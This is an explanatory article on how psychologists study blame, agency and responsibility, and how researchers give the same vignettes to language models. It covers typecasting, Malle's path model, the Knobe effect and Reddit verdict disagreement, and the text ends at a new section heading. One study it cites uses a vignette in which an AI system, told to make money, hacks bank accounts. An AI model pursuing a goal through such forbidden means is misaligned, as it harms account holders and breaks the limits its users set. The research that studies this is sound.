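# How language models assign moral agency and responsibility to people and to AI systems

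## What moral agency, responsibility and blame mean, and how they are measured

Language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies train them on large amounts of human writing, then train them further to work as assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these assistants moral questions, such as who caused an accident or whether a company should be held responsible for what its software did. Their replies contain judgements about who acted and who deserves blame. Psychologists have studied such judgements in people for decades, and researchers now use the same short stories and questionnaires to study them in language models.

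Most of the vocabulary comes from earlier research on people, and some words, especially "responsibility", have more than one meaning. An example can help distinguish these meanings. A woman in hospital is prescribed one milligram of a drug. The assistant preparing her dose enters ten milligrams, the pump delivers them, and she falls seriously ill. In one version of the case the assistant is a person, and in the other it is an AI system that reads the prescription and sets the pump.

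### Agents, patients and kinds of responsibility

A moral agent is someone or something that can do right or wrong and can bear responsibility for it. A moral patient is someone or something that others can wrong or benefit. *Moral Typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) uses theft as an example, which requires both a thief and a victim. An object that goes missing without a thief is only lost, and someone who takes an object without wronging a victim has merely acquired it. Most adults are both moral agents and moral patients, while a newborn is a moral patient but hardly an agent. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on how people see AI systems, applies the same two definitions to machines.

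Philosophers define moral agency in different ways. Gray and Wegner list definitions by which an agent is anything that causes an action, anything that can earn praise or blame, anything that knows right from wrong, or anything that can form intentions. The AI system that set the pump certainly caused something. People dispute whether it knows right from wrong or forms intentions, so two people who disagree about its agency may only be using different definitions.

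Causal responsibility is how far an agent brought about an outcome, whether or not it deserves blame. Suppose the supplier had shipped vials ten times stronger than their labels. An assistant who measured out the correct volume would still have helped cause the overdose, but few people would blame her. Blame is a negative judgement of an agent for an outcome. It depends on causal responsibility, intention, and the duty and ability to prevent the harm.

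In accident law, fault means falling short of the care that the law requires. Liability is the legal duty to pay for a harm or otherwise answer for it. Liability can fall on a party that nobody blames, since a hospital can owe the woman compensation for its employee's mistake even when no manager did anything wrong. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault when an AI system is involved, likewise separates moral blame from financial responsibility.

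People use "responsible" for nearly all of this in everyday speech. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, left the word out of their theory because they considered it "hopelessly equivocal". They cite research in which measures of responsibility mixed at least four things: wrongfulness, causality, foreknowledge and intention. Malle (2021) adds that the word can also mean an obligation or the capacity to make moral decisions. A rating of how "responsible" the dosing assistant was could therefore reflect any of these, and two respondents who both answer 6 out of 7 may be judging different things.

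The format of the question also affects the results. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) first had participants divide 100 per cent of the responsibility for an AI system's offence among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The next experiment asked how much each party was "at fault", with a separate seven-point scale for each. With percentages, participants who assign more responsibility to the AI must assign less to someone else, whereas separate scales let them give all four parties a 7. Percentages therefore make it much easier to find that blame "shifts" from people to machines, and Joo dropped the fixed total to avoid that kind of distortion.

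Blame also differs from wrongness and anger. People call an act wrong but blame an agent, and they can be angry at things that aren't agents, such as the weather. Malle and colleagues emphasise that blame requires what they call warrant. Someone can say that an act is "just wrong" without explaining why, but a person who blames the assistant has to be able to say why she deserves it. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the theory, attributes this requirement to the harm that blaming can do to the critic and the community as well as the accused. Outcomes also affect blame more than they affect judgements of wrongness. If two assistants make the same mistake and only one patient is harmed, people tend to blame that patient's assistant more, while their judgements of wrongness depend mainly on what each assistant believed and wanted.

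### Agency, experience and typecasting

Before people blame anything, they form a view of whether it has a mind. Psychologists call this mind perception and usually describe it along two dimensions, experience and agency. In a 2007 study that Gray and Wegner summarise, participants compared thirteen characters, two at a time, on eighteen mental capacities. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God, a robot and the participant. Factor analysis, a method for identifying a few dimensions behind many correlated answers, produced these two. Experience covered eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. Agency covered the other seven: self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Participants rated adults high on both, saw experience but little agency in babies and animals, and saw agency but little experience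 in the robot and God.

These dimensions correspond fairly well to the two moral roles. When participants judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, their choices correlated more strongly with agency than with experience. When they judged which character they would find it more painful to harm, their choices correlated more strongly with experience.

The two-part picture has held up under at least one other method. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, replaced the questions about hunger and planning with less direct rating scales and again found two dimensions, which they named emotion and intelligence. It is less tidy for robots. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, the first analysis of ratings of a robot gave three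 factors, with understanding emotions and morality as a factor of its own, and the researchers got the familiar two only by instructing the analysis to find two. That could matter for the dosing case. People who agree that a machine can plan may not think it can tell right from wrong, and a combined agency score would hide the difference. (People also tend to rate AI systems low on both dimensions; participants in Joo's first study gave them averages of 2.54 for agency and 1.57 for experience on a seven-point scale.)

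Moral typecasting is Gray and Wegner's further claim that seeing someone in one of the two roles makes it harder to see them in the other. Most moral events involve one party who acts and another who is acted upon, and Gray and Wegner propose that observers extend this division to how they see people in general. Someone they see as a doer of good or evil seems less able to suffer, and someone they see as a victim seems less deserving of blame. This claim seems to conflict with the 2007 result, in which agency and experience were statistically independent. Gray and Wegner answer that the same data can be read along different axes. If A is a character's agency score and E its experience score, then A + E measures how much mind people see in the character overall. Typecasting concerns A − E, which measures whether they see the character more as a doer or as a sufferer.

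In their first experiment, 69 people read that Sam pushes a tray of glasses off a table and a shard cuts Roger's leg. Pictures showed Sam and Roger each as either 5 or 25 years old. Participants rated the adult Sam as more responsible than the child Sam and his act as more intentional, and they expected the child Roger to feel more pain than the adult Roger. FORRT's *Moral typecasting*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, from a 2018 project that reran published studies in many laboratories, and records it as successful. With about 8,000 participants, the difference in responsibility was 0.95 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 in the original. The differences in intention and pain also reappeared, at 0.50 and 0.62.

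The replication succeeded, but it tested the least demanding part of the theory, because an adult can be both more responsible and less sensitive than a child for unrelated reasons. The later experiments in *Moral Typecasting* are better evidence because they raise one quality and look for a fall in the other. In *A Registered Replication Report for the moral typecasting effect*, Xiao planned to repeat several of them under a format in which a journal approves the design before data collection starts. Xiao's reasons, given on the poster *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*, were that the original samples were too small and that each judgement rested on a single rating. The plan was written before any data were collected and has no results, so it is not evidence for or against the theory.

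Under typecasting, a neutral party should also look more like an agent, and more blameworthy, when it appears beside someone who is clearly suffering. If this extends to machines, the dosing system should look more blameworthy when its error leaves a woman in agony than when the same error leaves her unharmed.

### The path model of blame

Malle and colleagues' path model describes how an observer gets from a bad event to a judgement of blame. In its default order the observer works through these questions:

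1. Has something happened that violates a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it? If not, the observer may be angry or sad, but there is nobody to blame.
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons? Good reasons can reduce blame to almost nothing, and bad ones raise it to the maximum.
5. If not, should the agent have prevented it, and could the agent have done so?

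An observer normally answers either question 4 or question 5, but not both. Malle and colleagues regard this split as the new part of their theory. Earlier accounts already included the idea that people blame intentional harm more. The path model adds that people look for different information depending on whether they think the harm was intended.

A tenfold overdose violates a norm, and the human assistant typed the number. Nothing suggests that she meant to, so the observer asks whether she should and could have prevented it. She clearly had a duty to, because preparing doses correctly is her job. Malle and colleagues expect people to check duty before ability because a person's role often establishes the duty, whereas ability depends on what the person knew and what tools she had. To be able to prevent the harm, she must have been able to foresee it and physically able to stop it. If the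 screen showed a warning and she clicked past it, she met both conditions, and observers will blame her a good deal. The legal idea of negligence grew out of this everyday judgment. If a software fault changed her 1 to a 10 after she had checked it, she could not have foreseen the harm or stopped it.

If it turns out that she entered the ten on purpose, the observer has to go back and consider her motives. The observer would blame her more if she wanted to sedate a troublesome patient, and less if she believed that a doctor had ordered an emergency dose. Researchers call a judgement about someone's motives a motive attribution.

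The evidence for this order comes largely from Malle's own laboratory. In one set of experiments, participants read about a bad event and could ask questions before deciding who was to blame. They mostly asked first about cause, then about intention once they knew an agent was involved, and then about reasons if the act was intentional. The order was the same when participants were instead offered pieces of information, even when they had only two seconds to accept or refuse each piece. Another experiment tested whether people consider different information for intentional and unintentional acts. Participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident, and gave a first rating of blame. They were slower to revise it after learning Eric's reason for doing it than after learning that he could have prevented it, as expected if learning a reason makes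 people reconsider whether the act was intentional. There is less evidence on duty, because most experiments use characters who obviously had one.

Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that blame and causal judgement may repeatedly influence each other as people think about how things could have gone differently. For example, an observer who learns that the assistant had been drinking may decide that her typing error contributed more to the harm than it first seemed. Malle and colleagues leave some room for this because they treat their order of steps as a default. People skip steps when the answers are clear from the event itself or when they already think they know what kind of person the agent is.

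In the AI version of the case, the second question is harder to answer. The overdose is the same and the system set the pump, but the company that built the system, the hospital that installed it and perhaps a nurse who approved its output also share in the cause. Malle and colleagues also require that an agent be eligible for blame, meaning that it can understand and remember norms and intentionally adjust its behaviour to them. Infants do not meet this requirement. A dosing system can store a maximum dose and block any dose above it, but people disagree about whether that amounts to understanding a norm. An observer who decides that it does not will probably look for somebody else to blame, as people look for the owner when a dog bites a child.

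Intention is even harder to judge in an AI system. In Malle's earlier research, people's ordinary concept of an intentional act has five components: desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness. An observer may not need to consider whether a system that misreads a prescription has intentions, because the error looks accidental whoever makes it. The question does arise if the system raised the dose to meet a target set by its designers. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model has no intentions of its own. On this account, its output gets its meaning from the people who wrote its training text and those who read the result, and picking the next word at random from a list of likely ones is not a choice. The main replies come from functionalists, who hold that a state that functions as an intention is an intention, and from philosophers who ascribe beliefs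 and aims to anything whose behaviour can be predicted well that way. Keshet rejects both. Questionnaires cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what an intention is.

If the system did act intentionally, the observer will want its reasons. A language model can supply some on request, but they may have little to do with how it arrived at the ten. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, give this as a reason not to rely on a model's explanations of its own answers. If the system did not act intentionally, the observer will ask whether it had a duty. The human assistant took on a role and can lose it, whereas the software has a task, and it is far from obvious that a task creates an obligation for the software rather than for the hospital that assigned it.

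Ability may be the only criterion that is easier to judge for the machine than for a person. Engineers can run the same prescription through the system again with a dose limit switched on and see whether the error disappears, which nobody can do with a tired assistant. It is harder for them to tell whether the system "could have foreseen" the harm, since it is unclear what would count as foreseeing.

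People still answer such questions about machines. In an experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately on causality, blame, foreseeability and what would have happened otherwise, and they judged the AI more harshly on all four.

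### Control and responsibility

The psychologist Bernard Weiner developed a related account, starting from how people explain success and failure. *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (Weiner, 1985) sorts perceived causes by three properties: whether the cause lies inside or outside the person, whether it is stable or temporary, and whether the person can control it. According to Yao (2023), Weiner at first treated "controllable" and "responsible" as synonyms. By 1995 the theory had separated them, with perceived control as the main factor that leads people to hold someone responsible.

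Weiner's theory also covers feelings and actions. According to Reisenzein (2014), it holds that people feel pity for someone whose trouble has an uncontrollable cause and anger at someone who could have controlled it, and that these feelings affect their willingness to help. Reisenzein considers the evidence for Weiner's account unusually extensive for a theory of emotion. The theory applies to both people in the dosing case. An assistant who slipped because she was texting will provoke more anger than one who fainted at the keyboard. The woman may get less sympathy if she had hidden another medicine that made the overdose worse.

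Control overlaps with the ability question in the path model but is not identical to it. Weiner's observer can hold people responsible for a controllable state, such as their own poverty or illness, without first finding that they broke a rule. "Control" is also ambiguous for AI systems, as it rarely is for people. It can mean the system's control over the pump or somebody's control over the system. A respondent who has the second sense in mind will assign more responsibility to the hospital.

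### How researchers measure these judgements in people

Most of this research uses vignettes, which are short stories written in two or more versions that differ in one detail. For the dosing case, one version would say "a pharmacy assistant" and the other "an AI system". The researcher assigns each participant to a version at random, so that the groups have a similar mix of strict and lenient people. If the groups give different answers, the changed detail is the likely reason. These answers also serve as a human baseline for any language model that later receives the same vignette and questions.

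Participants usually answer on a numbered scale, such as 1 ("no blame at all") to 7 ("a great deal of blame"). Careful researchers ask each participant several questions about the same idea and average the answers. They also check that the answers rise and fall together, commonly with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the answers become more consistent.

An effect size describes how big a difference is, independently of the scale. The common one, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers (their standard deviation):

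d = (average in version A − average in version B) / standard deviation

In the 2018 repeat of the broken-glass experiment, the average responsibility rating was 5.41 for the adult and 3.77 for the child. Dividing this gap of 1.64 points by the typical spread of the answers, about 1.7 points, gives the reported effect size of 0.95. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Effect size differs from statistical significance, which concerns whether a difference could easily be due to chance. With 8,000 participants, even a trivial difference will pass a significance test.

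### Giving the same measures to a language model

Researchers usually adapt human experiments for language models by treating each new conversation as one participant. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) gave eight published experiments to GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat. For most experiments, they collected 100 responses from each model and cleared the conversation history before each one. They instructed the models to reply with a number from the scale, without explanation. In one experiment, a company's chairman starts a profitable programme while saying that he does not care how it affects the environment. The programme harms the environment in one version and helps it in the other. The models rated how much blame or praise he deserved and then answered whether he had acted intentionally, in the same order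 as the human participants.

Wu and Dreher used a more elaborate version in 2026. They gave five models the story of a doctor who either keeps silent about fraudulent billing or reports it. The models rated the doctor's motives and character on six-point scales that an earlier study had used with people. For each variant of the story, Wu and Dreher simulated 200 raters per model, each given an age, gender and student status drawn to match the human samples.

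In experiments on people, random assignment evens out differences between participants, but 100 conversations with one model contain no such differences unless the researcher writes them in. The conversations otherwise vary by chance in the model's choice of words. Small features of the text can then matter a good deal. Almeida and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options on a political scale for half of their runs, because an earlier GPT-3 model had called itself conservative with one order and liberal with the other.

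Models also sometimes fail to give usable answers, which people seldom do. Out of 100 attempts at a questionnaire on moral values, Claude 2.1 produced 25 usable sets of answers, and Llama 2 produced 23. In an experiment on deception, Llama 2 never kept to the required format, so Almeida and colleagues left it out of the comparison. Researchers normally discard such replies, so the averages describe only the times the model complied.

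A less obvious problem is that effect sizes depend on how much the answers vary. In the harmful version of the chairman story, people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.32, while the models' averaged 0.30. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, so a one-point difference between two versions would give a d of about 0.8 at the human standard deviation and 3.3 at the models'. Almeida and colleagues found effect sizes of up to 11 for the models in this experiment, a figure almost unheard of in research on people. It mostly reflects how uniform the models' answers were. Comparisons between people and models should therefore report the raw difference in points alongside d.

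Wu and Dreher found the same problem at the top of the scale. Across their five models, 45 to 71 per cent of responses gave the maximum score to all three questions about whether the doctor acted from duty. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent answers are across questions, was still high, at 0.82 to 0.99 for the models and 0.82 to 0.97 for people. Wu and Dreher conclude that consistent answers are not enough to show that a scale works for a model as it does for people. This is one of several reasons to doubt that these measures are valid for models.

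Part of the spread in a model's answers also comes from temperature, a setting the researcher chooses that controls how often the model departs from its most likely answer. The chance of answer k is proportional to exp(z_k / T), where z_k is the model's score for that answer and T is the temperature. A low T concentrates nearly all the probability on one answer, and a high T spreads it out. After some trial runs, Almeida and colleagues chose 1.2 for GPT-4, 0.95 for Gemini Pro and 0.85 for the other two models, and they warn that the same value is not equivalent across models. Human samples have no such setting, so a standard deviation from a model is hard to compare with one from people.

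Researchers can avoid sampling if they can read the model's probabilities directly. Suppose a model rating the dosing assistant's blame gives a probability of 0.1 to "5", 0.6 to "6" and 0.3 to "7". Researchers can calculate its average rating from a single run of the vignette: 0.1 × 5 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.2. The same probabilities also give the spread, without the noise of drawing only 100 answers. Almeida and colleagues could not do this because they had no way to extract the probabilities from any of their four models. They note that it is possible with base models, the versions that exist before developers train them into assistants. Reading probabilities is less useful for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the final probabilities depend on the reasoning in that particular run, so researchers still need many runs.

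## The view that models have absorbed human patterns of blame

The simplest explanation for humanlike moral judgements in a language model is that the model learned them from people. Its training text includes trial reports, advice columns, novels and arguments between strangers, and much of it involves blaming someone. To predict such text well, a model has to learn how verdicts vary with details such as whether a driver was drunk, whether he meant to cause harm and whether anyone died. On this view, it learns people's mistakes in the same way. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model of raw text into an assistant, should increase the resemblance, because it relies partly on answers that people have written or rated.

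Researchers can test this view. If it is correct, the details that change people's judgments of a published vignette should change a model's judgments by about the same amount. Different models should largely agree, because they learned from similar text. Models should also assign blame as people do when a machine causes the harm, for instance in accidents with driverless cars.

### The correlation of 0.95

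The best-known evidence comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues. They took 464 short scenarios from five published papers, including yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. They gave 16 of these to GPT-3.5 as examples, and it rated the rest from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation stayed above 0.93 in separate comparisons by gender and age group. Checks found no sign that the model had memorised the answers from its training text.

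Dillion and colleagues suggest that moral judgement may be an easy case for a language model because much of it depends on features that are explicit in the text, such as an agent who acts on purpose, some damage and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. It did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, as people did, and it was harsher than people about killing enemies in war.

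The correlation is impressive, but it shows less than it first appears to. If a model rated every scenario exactly one point more harshly than people did, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. The scenarios also range from rescues to cruelty, so a rater who could do little more than tell good deeds from bad ones would score well. In addition, the ratings measure how wrong an act is, which is different from how much blame someone deserves for it.

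The paper's answer to the question in its title was fairly modest, though the question drew more attention. Dillion and colleagues call their finding "just one anecdote" and expect models to supplement human participants by helping researchers develop hypotheses, try out questions and double-check results. They also note that each model can stand in for only a single participant, because it tends to reduce many people's views to the most common opinion.

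Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, replied that none of these uses replaces human participants. Their best argument is that when a model gives a surprising answer to a new vignette, researchers cannot tell whether they have discovered something about people or a quirk of the model until they ask some people. By then, they no longer need the model's answer. Later critics went further. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists treating a model as the average human as one of the fallacies, and Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that models and people diverge when a small rewording changes what a scenario means.

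### Eight experiments on four models

Almeida and colleagues' test was harder because it repeated experiments that vary one detail at a time, which shows what a judgement depends on. The table gives the correlation between each model's average answers and people's for six of the eight experiments. Dashes mark cases with too few usable answers.

| Experiment | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 |
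|---|---|---|---|---|
| When deception is acceptable | 0.96 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Whether someone broke a rule | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Hindsight, one outcome shown | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Hindsight, both outcomes shown | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Whether consent was valid | 0.58 | 0.13 | – | 0.39 |
| Who caused an outcome | 0.68 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.40 |

The hindsight experiments fit the view well. If two friends drive home equally drunk and only one hits a pedestrian, people judge that one more harshly and also come to think that an accident was more likely all along. Three of the four models showed a stronger form of the same bias. The largest effect in people was 0.83 standard deviations, while the effects in these three models ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Part of the difference arises because the models' answers had, on average, about half the spread of people's. That would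 double an effect size, but the largest effect in the models was about seven times the largest in people.

People who see both outcomes mostly correct themselves, although they still assign more blame and punishment after a bad outcome. GPT-4 followed that pattern. Claude 2.1's effects stayed large, and most of Llama 2's grew. Yet this experiment produced some of the highest correlations in the table. One likely reason is that it mixed percentages with seven-point scales, so averages differed widely between questions, for people and models alike, for a reason unrelated to morality.

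The causation experiment matters more for blame, since an observer normally has to identify a cause before blaming anyone. Billy and Suzy both enter a room at nine and set off a motion detector, although Billy's boss had told him to stay away. If the detector needs two people to trigger it, people see Billy as more of a cause than they would if he had been allowed in, and all four models did the same. If one person is enough, people see Billy as less of a cause for breaking the rule, presumably because the alarm would have gone off without him. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro still rated him as more of a cause. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 rated him as less of a cause, as people do, but by amounts that could be due to chance. The model that correlated best with people in this experiment therefore failed to reproduce the second, more subtle effect.

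The models also disagreed with people about consent. People accepted the consent of someone who was able to think a decision through but didn't. The models rated that consent lower than consent given after careful thought, which is closer to what philosophers and lawyers say.

Memorisation could explain some of the successes, because the older vignettes are widely available online, but it probably doesn't explain all of them. Models also matched people on the deception and hindsight experiments, which were unpublished or very new at the time. Almeida and colleagues conclude that the same details usually affect the judgements of both models and people, but that the more ambitious proposals for replacing human participants with models are "clearly off the mark, at least right now". They tested models from 2023 and expected results to vary between areas of moral judgement.

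### The Knobe effect

One of the eight experiments has since become a test case for where these patterns come from. It uses the philosopher Joshua Knobe's 2003 story about a chairman who doesn't care how his profitable programme affects the environment. The chairman's attitude is the same whether the programme does harm or good, but 82 per cent of participants said he harmed the environment intentionally, and only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally.

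Large international teams have replicated the result. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of research on moral judgement, reports that it holds across ages and stories, and that people are also more likely to say that the harmful chairman knew about, decided on and favoured the outcome. This is hard to reconcile with the path model of blame, in which observers decide whether an act was intentional before they decide how much blame it deserves, because the badness of the outcome seems to affect the judgement of intent. Some philosophers regard this effect as a bias, while Knobe has argued that moral considerations are part of how people ordinarily understand intention.

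All four models in Almeida and colleagues' experiment showed the effect. Three of them, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1, called the harm intentional in every usable run and the help unintentional in every run, whereas about a fifth of people disagree. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), GPT-3.5 departed even further from the human pattern. People blame the harmful chairman far more than they praise the helpful one, but GPT-3.5 gave the maximum blame in every run and the maximum praise in 516 of 520 runs.

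#### Before and after fine-tuning

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether the effect comes from raw text or from fine-tuning. They used open models that developers had released in both forms: a pretrained version, which has only learned to continue text, and a fine-tuned version. Each version read 80 stories, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model then rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally he caused the deaths. Raimondi and colleagues collected 283 answers per story and defined the Knobe effect as a simple gap:

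gap = average rating for harmful side effects − average rating for helpful ones

For comparison, 22 people who judged 20 of the 80 stories averaged 7.62 for harmful side effects and 4.47 for helpful ones, a gap of 3.15.

| Model | Pretrained: harmful | Pretrained: helpful | Gap | Fine-tuned: harmful | Fine-tuned: helpful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
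| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

(The numbers in the names give each model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside it.)

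The pretrained models barely distinguished the two kinds of story, but every fine-tuned model distinguished them. The fine-tuned models matched people only loosely, since the gap between their ratings of the two kinds was about half the human gap for Llama and Mistral and nearly twice the human gap for the largest Gemma. Fine-tuning also made Llama and Mistral rate helpful side effects as more intentional than before, so part of the change was a general shift toward rating things as intentional.

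#### Looking for the effect inside the models

A language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each of its layers adjusts in turn. The final list determines the answer. Raimondi and colleagues first compared the activations for harmful and helpful stories at every layer. The differences were small throughout the pretrained models but large in the fine-tuned models, mainly from the middle layers onward.

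A difference in activations might have nothing to do with the rating, so the next step was to intervene. The method, called layer patching, works like this:

1. Run a story through the pretrained model and save its activations at one layer.
2. Run the same story through the fine-tuned model, and at that layer replace its activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers of the fine-tuned model finish the calculation, and record the rating.
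4. Do this for all 80 stories and work out the gap.
5. Start again with the next layer.

Without any retraining, patching at the most effective layer cut the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in the 8B Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in the 9B Gemma.

It is more doubtful that the patching located the effect in a single layer. The activations at a layer carry forward everything that the earlier layers computed, so replacing them at layer 11 amounts to running the first 11 layers of the pretrained model, followed by the rest of the fine-tuned one. Patching at the last layer would more or less return the pretrained model's own answer, which hardly showed the effect, so the informative result is how early patching works. For their tests of side effects, Raimondi and colleagues patched at layer 11 in Llama, 15 in Mistral and 19 in Gemma, all of which gave small gaps. Llama has 32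 layers, so its later layers seem unable to produce the effect without the changes that fine-tuning made in earlier ones.

Those tests covered four standard benchmarks, and average scores fell by no more than about 1.5 percentage points. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods, Mistral dropped from 56 to 46 per cent, close to its pretrained score of 43. The patch apparently undid some useful training along with the bias.

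#### Where the pattern comes from

If these results hold up, a humanlike pattern of blame can come from fine-tuning as well as from raw text. The people who write and rate answers for fine-tuning may influence it as much as the millions who wrote the training text, and a company could strengthen or weaken the pattern by changing how it fine-tunes. Raimondi and colleagues could not determine whether imitation of written answers or training on people's preferences was responsible.

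The pretrained models' ratings may be flat simply because a model that has only learned to continue text puts a fairly arbitrary number after the word "Answer". Such numbers would average out to about the same for both kinds of story. Asking the pretrained models about a carefully planned act and a plain accident would help to test this. If their ratings for those two cases did not differ either, their answers about side effects would mean little.

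Other evidence gives pretraining a larger role. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 pretrained and fine-tuned models. To find a direction inside each model for a moral concern such as loyalty, they averaged the model's activations over stories about that concern and subtracted the average over contrasting stories. They checked these directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. The distinctions were already present after pretraining, and fine-tuning rearranged some of them. A pretrained model may thus contain moral distinctions that it doesn't use when asked for a number. Raimondi and colleagues similarly say that the asymmetry they found was latent in the pretrained models and that fine-tuning brought it out.

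In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by experiment. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on both models' instruction data, using three random seeds for each combination. They then scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a later estimate. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. Fine-tuning could still push a bias in either direction. On a scale from −1 to 1, the tendency to let prior beliefs affect judgements of valid arguments rose from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 and fell from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo.

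The 32 biases did not include the Knobe effect, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. Pretraining could determine which biases a model is prone to, and fine-tuning could determine which of them appear in its answers. Researchers could test this for blame by swapping the fine-tuning data between Llama and Gemma and then giving both models Raimondi and colleagues' 80 stories.

### Everyday conflicts from Reddit

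The first serious problem for this view is how models judge ordinary quarrels. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters can blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information, and the comment with the most net votes gives the official verdict. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 of these posts, choosing recent ones to avoid posts in the training data. Each model judged every post three times, except GPT-4, which judged each post twice because of the cost.

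The models' verdicts varied widely. Redditors blamed the poster alone in 17 per cent of cases. GPT-4 did so in 13 per cent, Claude Haiku in 8, GPT-3.5 in 31 and Llama 2 in 79. Mistral blamed nobody in 39 per cent of cases and both sides in 36. The seven models gave four different verdicts on a post by someone who refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for an 18-year-old sister with social anxiety. The top Redditor blamed the poster because the sister's need was urgent, which most of the models did not mention.

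Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Claude Haiku agreed with its own earlier verdicts at 0.89 and GPT-4 at 0.85. Mistral, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.71, and Gemma and Llama 2 around 0.4. Agreement between models was much lower. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which come from the same company, reached only 0.31, and GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku 0.13. Llama 2 and Mistral scored below zero against every other model. GPT-4 agreed most with Redditors, at 0.34.

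If the models had all absorbed one human pattern of blame, they should have agreed with each other far more than they did. Random variation cannot be the main reason they disagreed, because most models were fairly consistent with themselves. Sachdeva and van Nuenen point to differences in training data and fine-tuning, which fits the evidence that fine-tuning alters judgements of intention.

Defenders of the view have some good replies. Alpha is a strict measure when one verdict dominates. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 each put the other party at fault in nearly nine posts out of ten, so they would agree on about 77 per cent of posts by chance, and alpha discounts that agreement. Some of the disagreement also concerned the forum's vocabulary. Mistral often considered whether anyone literally deserved the word "asshole", which Redditors use just to assign fault. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen pooled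 the seven models' verdicts, the share of commenters who blamed the poster rose with the number of models that did, at least until the models were nearly unanimous. The models may have learned a common human pattern that each one distorts in its own way. But a person asking for advice normally consults only one model, and so gets that model's distortion.

Redditors are mostly young, and they are more often male, liberal and educated than the general population. They also hear only the poster's side.

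Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a questionnaire on moral values and found that models from most of the major developers differed from one another and from a nationally representative sample of people. The differences grew as the models became more capable, although newer models might be expected to agree more than the seven earlier ones, several of which were small. The questionnaire measures which values matter to a respondent, not whom the respondent blames, so it is still unknown whether newer models also disagree more about quarrels like those on Reddit.

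## The view that models reach similar verdicts on different grounds

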